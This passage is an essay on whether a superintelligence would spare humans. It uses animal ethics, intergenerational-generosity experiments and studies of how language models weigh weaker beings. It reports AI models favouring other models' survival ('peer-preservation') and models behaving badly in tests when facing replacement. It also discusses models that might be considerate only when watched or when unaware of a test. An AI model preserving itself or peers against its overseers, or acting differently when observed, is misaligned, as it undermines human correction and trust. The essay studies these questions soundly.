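Both interpretations fit the pattern that people are kinder to animals when it takes little effort or money. A cook can kill a lobster quickly and still serve it, but giving up meat is a bigger sacrifice. This is mildly encouraging for humans, because a superintelligence could probably spare them very easily. But wealth also lets people buy more of what they already wanted, including meat. Australia, Canada and the United States are among the countries that slaughter the most land animals per person, according to Faunalytics, though exports account for some of this.

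The kind of concern also matters. Animal welfare laws mostly regulate how people keep and kill animals, not whether they may kill them. Hume similarly thought humans would owe much weaker creatures gentle treatment but not rights. A superintelligence that followed the same standard could kill every human if it did so painlessly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Writers on AI draw different lessons from how humans treat animals. Vinge thought human kindness to weaker beings would be a hopeful sign, while Hendrycks used the treatment of cows as a warning. Van Belle treats animal ethics as one of the few models of how a much more sentient being might regard a less sentient one. He observes that the public and policymakers generally favour reducing animal suffering but give animals much less protection than people. This fits his expectation that a superintelligence would put its own needs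 first.

Some people also argue that humans should treat animals better now, so that a stronger species couldn't use human conduct to justify mistreating humans. This would matter only if the stronger species wanted a consistent justification, and a superintelligence that simply wanted land wouldn't need one.

How humans treat animals is a poor test of the Meta-Golden Rule as a bargain, because few people expect a superior species to rule them. For a pig farmer, *D* is roughly zero, so the bargain gives him no reason to be kind to his pigs. Many people do believe in a god who judges them, but few seem to think the judgement depends much on how they treat chickens. Human behaviour towards animals therefore shows what the powerful do when they don't expect a superior to treat them the same way, and is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence that fears its successor would do.

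Humans also want animals for their bodies. People breed billions of chickens to eat them, and a superintelligence probably wouldn't want anything similar from humans. It would have less reason to farm humans, but also less reason to keep any alive. Wild animals living where someone wants to build a road may be a closer comparison than caged hens.

A better test of the bargain would put people between someone weaker and someone stronger, and measure whether they were kinder to the weaker person when they expected to be at the stronger person's mercy.

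## What do people and present AI systems do in comparable situations?

No superintelligence exists to test, so the nearest evidence comes from today's AI systems and from people who have both predecessors and successors. Most experiments on people concern intergenerational dilemmas, in which one person or group decides how much to leave for the next. A "generation" can be a single person who does a short task and goes home. Each generation has complete power over the next, which can't reward or punish it.

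In these experiments, the person before you is your superior and the person after you is your inferior. When you decide what to leave your inferior, you already know how your superior treated you. But a superintelligence would have to decide how to treat humans before it found out how its successor would treat it.

*The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) distinguishes two motives. Under *moral reciprocity*, you treat the next generation as you would have liked the previous one to treat you. This is almost the Meta-Golden Rule, except that it refers to past treatment. Under *intergenerational reciprocity*, you pass on the treatment you actually received. Someone who inherited a polluted river would clean it up under moral reciprocity, but might leave it dirty under intergenerational reciprocity. Most of the experiments measure whether people pass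 on what they received.

### Passing on what you received

*A Golden Rule over Time* (Wade-Benzoni, 2002) reports four studies in which the previous generation's behaviour influenced how people treated the next one. According to Wade-Benzoni and Tost, participants with generous predecessors said they wanted to "repay the debt". They also took their predecessors' behaviour as a sign of what was appropriate in an unfamiliar situation.

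Generous predecessors usually leave more money, so their successors might give more simply because they have more to give. Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues (2022), in *Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence*, describe a way to rule this out. Two predecessors each leave $6, but one started with $8 and the other with $24. Their successors have equal amounts to share and differ only in whether their predecessor was generous.

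Bosetti and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with 1,378 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person started with 50 cents, or 70 cents if their predecessor had contributed, and could give up 10 cents so that the next person would get 20 cents more. In the control group, 68 per cent contributed if their predecessor had, and 46 per cent if their predecessor hadn't.

These figures imply that kindness in such a chain would neither spread to everyone nor die out. Let *q* be the share of people who contribute in the long run. If each person's choice depends only on their predecessor's, then

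*q* = 0.68*q* + 0.46(1 − *q*),

which gives a *q* of about 0.59. But humans depend mainly on what the first superintelligence does, and a good long-run average wouldn't help them if it was one of the exceptions.

The 46 per cent may be the more useful figure, because these people had received nothing from their predecessor and could expect nothing from their successor. Nearly half of them still gave up a fifth of their money for a stranger. The sums were tiny, though, and someone who gives away 10 cents might not give away a tenth of their salary.

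Bosetti and colleagues asked other participants to guess, before choosing, how many of the next four people would contribute. Among those whose predecessor hadn't contributed, the share who contributed rose from 46 to 57 per cent, but it hardly changed among the rest. The researchers think the question shifted people's attention from how their predecessor had treated them to the future. A superintelligence might similarly be kinder if it thought about its successors, but the participants were thinking about people below them, not a future superior.

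Some people react against a bad example. A third of the participants said their predecessor's decision was irrelevant to their own, but these participants tended to do the opposite of what their predecessor had done.

### Does greed spread more easily than generosity?

*Paying It Forward* (Gray, Ward and Norton, 2014) compared how readily people pass on good and bad treatment. The researchers recruited 100 people at subway stations and tourist spots in a north-eastern US city. Most of them opened an envelope and learned that a stranger dividing $6 had left them nothing, $3 or all $6. Each then divided another $6 with someone new. A control group divided $6 without being part of an earlier split.

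People who had received nothing gave away $1.36 on average, less than the control group. People who had received all $6 gave away $3.71, which is close to an equal split. This was not significantly more than people gave after receiving an equal split, even though those who received all $6 had rated that as more than fair.

A second experiment, also with 100 people, checked whether those who received more gave more because they were richer. Each participant rolled a die for a chance to win $6 before opening the envelope. Winning did not significantly affect how much they gave, but the stranger's treatment of them did. Gray and colleagues then found the same pattern with pleasant and tedious tasks instead of money.

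Bad moods seem to explain much of the difference. In the last experiment, 165 participants each divided two good tasks and two bad ones between themselves and a stranger. After being treated greedily, those who looked at abstract art gave the stranger 0.37 good tasks on average, while those who looked at cartoons gave 0.78. Cartoons made no significant difference among people who had been treated generously.

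A superintelligence that behaved like these participants would pass on the treatment it had received while humans had power over it, and once it was stronger than humans, they would be among the weaker beings it treated that way. Humans would therefore gain a lot by treating AI systems fairly instead of greedily, but little more by being generous. The superintelligence might not show the same pattern, because nobody knows whether it would have anything like a bad mood. Even without moods, it might imitate the pattern if it had learned from human writing that victims take revenge on whoever is nearest.

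### Fairness looks different from above

An agent following the Meta-Golden Rule applies the same standard to what it expects from its superiors and what it owes its inferiors. People seem to find this difficult. Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe a series of experiments in which people judged how much one generation should leave for the next. Those in the earlier generation considered a smaller amount fair than those in the later one did. Neutral advisers mostly agreed with the later generation, so the earlier generation, which held the power, seemed to be the biased one.

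Someone who applied a higher standard to their superiors than to their inferiors could sincerely believe they were following the rule. A superintelligence might likewise expect its successor to give it a spare planet, yet think a small island generous enough for humans. Greater intelligence might help it notice this inconsistency or find better excuses for it.

Power often makes people selfish, but Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that complete power over people who have no say can have the opposite effect. In a negotiation, you expect the other side to defend its own interests. If it can't, you alone are responsible for what happens to it, and you may feel this responsibility more strongly. In some of the experiments they review, people left more for the next generation when there was a chance that it would otherwise get nothing.

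Humans facing a superintelligence would have no say either, which on this account might help them. But people have complete power over farm animals, and few seem to feel much responsibility for them. The participants in these experiments were deciding about other people. Wade-Benzoni and Tost report that people are more generous towards those they see as members of their own group, even if they never meet them. A superintelligence might see later AI systems, but not humans, as members of its own group.

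### When most are kind and one is not

If there were several superintelligences, humans might need all of them to be kind. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied a similar problem with a game in which groups of five share a pool of 100 units. Each player can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing.

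The researchers started 20 pools, with an 80 per cent chance after each group that another would follow. When players chose individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, only four had refilled, and by the fourth group none was left. This is partly because, if each player independently has a 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, all five will do so only about 15 per cent of the time.

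In another version, each player voted on how much to take and everyone then took the median amount, so three players who voted for 10 units could overrule two who wanted 20. All 20 pools survived, even though the players still had nothing to gain from later groups. But when the vote bound only three players in each group and the other two took what they liked, most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial one.

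If nine of ten superintelligences were kind, the outcome could therefore still be fatal for humans unless the nine could stop the tenth from taking the Earth by itself. The result also depends on most players being kind, since a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

None of these experiments tests the bargain directly, because the players' treatment of the weaker party never affects how a stronger one will treat them, so *D* is zero. The experiments do show that many people are kind to those below them anyway, and that this kindness depends on how they have been treated themselves, whom they identify with and the rules for making decisions.

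### How language models weigh weaker beings

A few researchers have tested how today's language models regard animals, which is the closest available comparison with how a stronger AI might regard humans. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used 1,003 test items to test whether models recognised and condemned statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The models were good at recognising such statements but rarely condemned them.

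On standard psychological questionnaires, the models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did. But when the models had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than people did. They also often accepted justifications for harming farm animals but refused to justify harming other animals.

The models put humans first, but the researchers tentatively suggest that this may have been a response to mental ability rather than species. When a human and an animal had equal abilities, the models showed no preference between them. When the animal was more capable, they tended to save it instead of the human. A superintelligence that kept this principle would rank humans below itself and below many other AI systems.

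In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers would make harm to animals more or less likely. They used thousands of questions, some taken from Reddit post titles and others generated for the test. The results varied by model and by kind of animal, so language models don't have a single attitude towards weaker beings.

Potter and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI models sometimes favour the survival of other AI models, a tendency they call "peer-preservation". But loyalty to other AI systems isn't the same as kindness to inferiors, and it might make a superintelligence readier to destroy humans if it saw them as a threat to its peers.

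There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a model applies the same principle to how more capable agents should treat it and how it should treat less capable ones. Researchers could easily model one on the experiments on fairness between generations. They could ask a model what share of a data centre a more capable successor should reserve for it. In a separate conversation, they could ask the same model what share it should reserve for a weaker system, or for humans who wanted the electricity. If it asked for 10 per cent and offered 1 per cent, it would have the same bias as the people in the earlier generation.

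### What a model's answer is worth

Even a model that gave the same answer in both directions might not be following the rule. Language models learn by predicting text, and human writing contains many statements of the Golden Rule, nearly all of them approving. It also contains stories about merciful and merciless machines, and essays arguing that a superintelligence should spare humans. Developers then train models to give answers that people like. A model asked about the Meta-Golden Rule will therefore probably praise it, whatever it would do with real power.

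A student who has memorised the answers to last year's ethics exam is in a similar position. She may believe what she writes, but we can't tell from her marks whether she would return a lost wallet. To find out, we would have to see what she does when nobody has told her it is a test.

Researchers could make the model less likely to echo its training text by avoiding familiar language. They could describe three computer programs that share a limited supply of memory, without mentioning the Golden Rule or superintelligence, and have the model play the program of intermediate power. They could also vary how much it would lose by being generous and whether it expected the stronger program to find out. If it were generous only when the stronger program was watching, that would suggest a bargain. Generosity even when nobody could know would be better evidence of a settled disposition, provided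 the model didn't suspect a test.

Today's models are also in the wrong position to show how a superintelligence would treat humans. They have little power over humans, and humans decide whether to replace them. A model that is considerate towards people now may be considerate only towards those with more power than it has. Someone following Sagan's Tin Rule, which is to flatter those above you and mistreat those below, would behave the same way.

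### Human conduct as evidence

A numerical example illustrates Vinge's idea that human kindness is evidence about other powerful minds. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that powerful minds are generally kind to weaker ones. You also think there is an 80 per cent chance that humans would be kind if that is true, and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. If you then find that humans are kind, your estimate should rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

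Human kindness is much weaker evidence about other powerful minds if it comes from something peculiar to humans, such as having evolved in small groups, raising helpless children or feeling distress when others suffer. If you think humans would have a 70 per cent chance of being kind even if powerful minds generally aren't, the same finding raises the probability that powerful minds are generally kind to only 53 per cent. Human behaviour is also mixed, since many people leave money for strangers but humans keep billions of animals in factory farms.

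Becoming kinder to improve the evidence about powerful minds wouldn't make those minds any kinder, just as giving up chewing gum wouldn't change your genes. Anyone who knew why we had changed would also learn little from the change. By Oesterheld's reasoning, our choice could be evidence about agents who think as we do, but a superintelligence probably wouldn't resemble us closely enough for our choice to be strong evidence of how it would act.

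### Human conduct as training data

Human conduct could also affect AI systems directly, because they learn from what people write. If people treated weaker beings better, the text that models learn from would describe more of this behaviour and the reasons for it. The results on farm animals in *Speciesism in AI* look like an example of this effect, since the models seem to have learned both the principle that cruelty is wrong and the exceptions that people usually make to it.

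A superintelligence whose training made it care about weaker beings, or at least act as though it did, could be kind even if *D* were zero. Van Belle's advice to remove hateful material from training data makes more sense as a way to shape how an AI treats weaker beings than as a way to impress a future judge.

However, it is hard to predict what a model will learn from a set of examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected thousands of datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Machine-learning researchers who studied some of these datasets picked out a resulting behaviour 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Records of human kindness could have unexpected effects too. From thousands of accounts of people rescuing dogs, a model might learn to protect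 weaker beings, to protect those it finds appealing, or to keep them as pets.

Changing how people behave may also be a slow way to change what models are trained on. A developer could select kinder text or write new examples in an afternoon, while ending factory farming might take decades. But people's conduct would still matter, because a capable model could infer from slaughter statistics that people don't live by the uplifting stories in its training data.

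### Human conduct as a precedent

Humans currently have power over AI systems, so they can set a precedent by how they treat systems that are no longer useful to them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that define a trained model, so keeping them means the company could in principle run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they had about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

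The company gave several reasons. Some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users were attached to older models, and researchers could still learn from those models. It also said models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though it was very uncertain about this. Earlier in 2025 it had let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case models have welfare.

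These commitments resemble what a superintelligence might want from its successor, which is not to be erased. The company gives up very little to keep them, so they are weak evidence of what humans would do for AI systems if it required a real sacrifice. But humans may need only mercy that is easy for a superintelligence to give, so a precedent that the strong preserve the weak when it is easy could be enough.

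Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its old models, but it did not promise to keep the models running. A superintelligence that copied this policy exactly might interview humans and then archive them as brain scans. Storing old models is therefore an incomplete example to set if humans want to go on living under a superintelligence.

People may respond to a predecessor's good intentions even when the results are poor. In later research, Wade-Benzoni and two colleagues ran five studies on generosity towards future people (Medical Xpress, 2018). Bosetti and colleagues cite the resulting paper, "It's the thought that counts over time...", as evidence that people copy what their predecessor seems to have intended as well as what he or she did. A superintelligence that judged in this way might give humans credit for trying to treat AI systems well, even if they had misunderstood what those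 systems needed.

A superintelligence might not feel bound by anything humans have done. A judge follows precedent because the law requires it and a higher court can overturn her decision, but no law or court would have that power over a superintelligence. People often follow precedent in unequal relationships without any such authority. Alicia Chen, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues at MIT studied when people expect favours to alternate. According to Neuroscience News, Saxe suggests that people in hierarchies may follow precedent because it is easier than keeping track of whose turn it is. That reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which could keep track of every favour.

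One reply is that a precedent can influence an agent without binding it. Drivers in France, for example, keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do so. The pension scheme between AI systems also depends on what each system expects later ones to do, and a well-known example could make systems more likely to expect support. A superintelligence might see that humans had preserved older AI systems, preserve humans in turn, and hope that its successor would continue the practice.

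This reply works only if how the successor behaves would depend on how the superintelligence behaves. The superintelligence would also have to decide which precedent humans had set. Humans have preserved some retired AI models, but they have also driven many species to extinction and filled farms with animals they don't regard as equals. A superintelligence could follow either example and claim to be doing as humans did.
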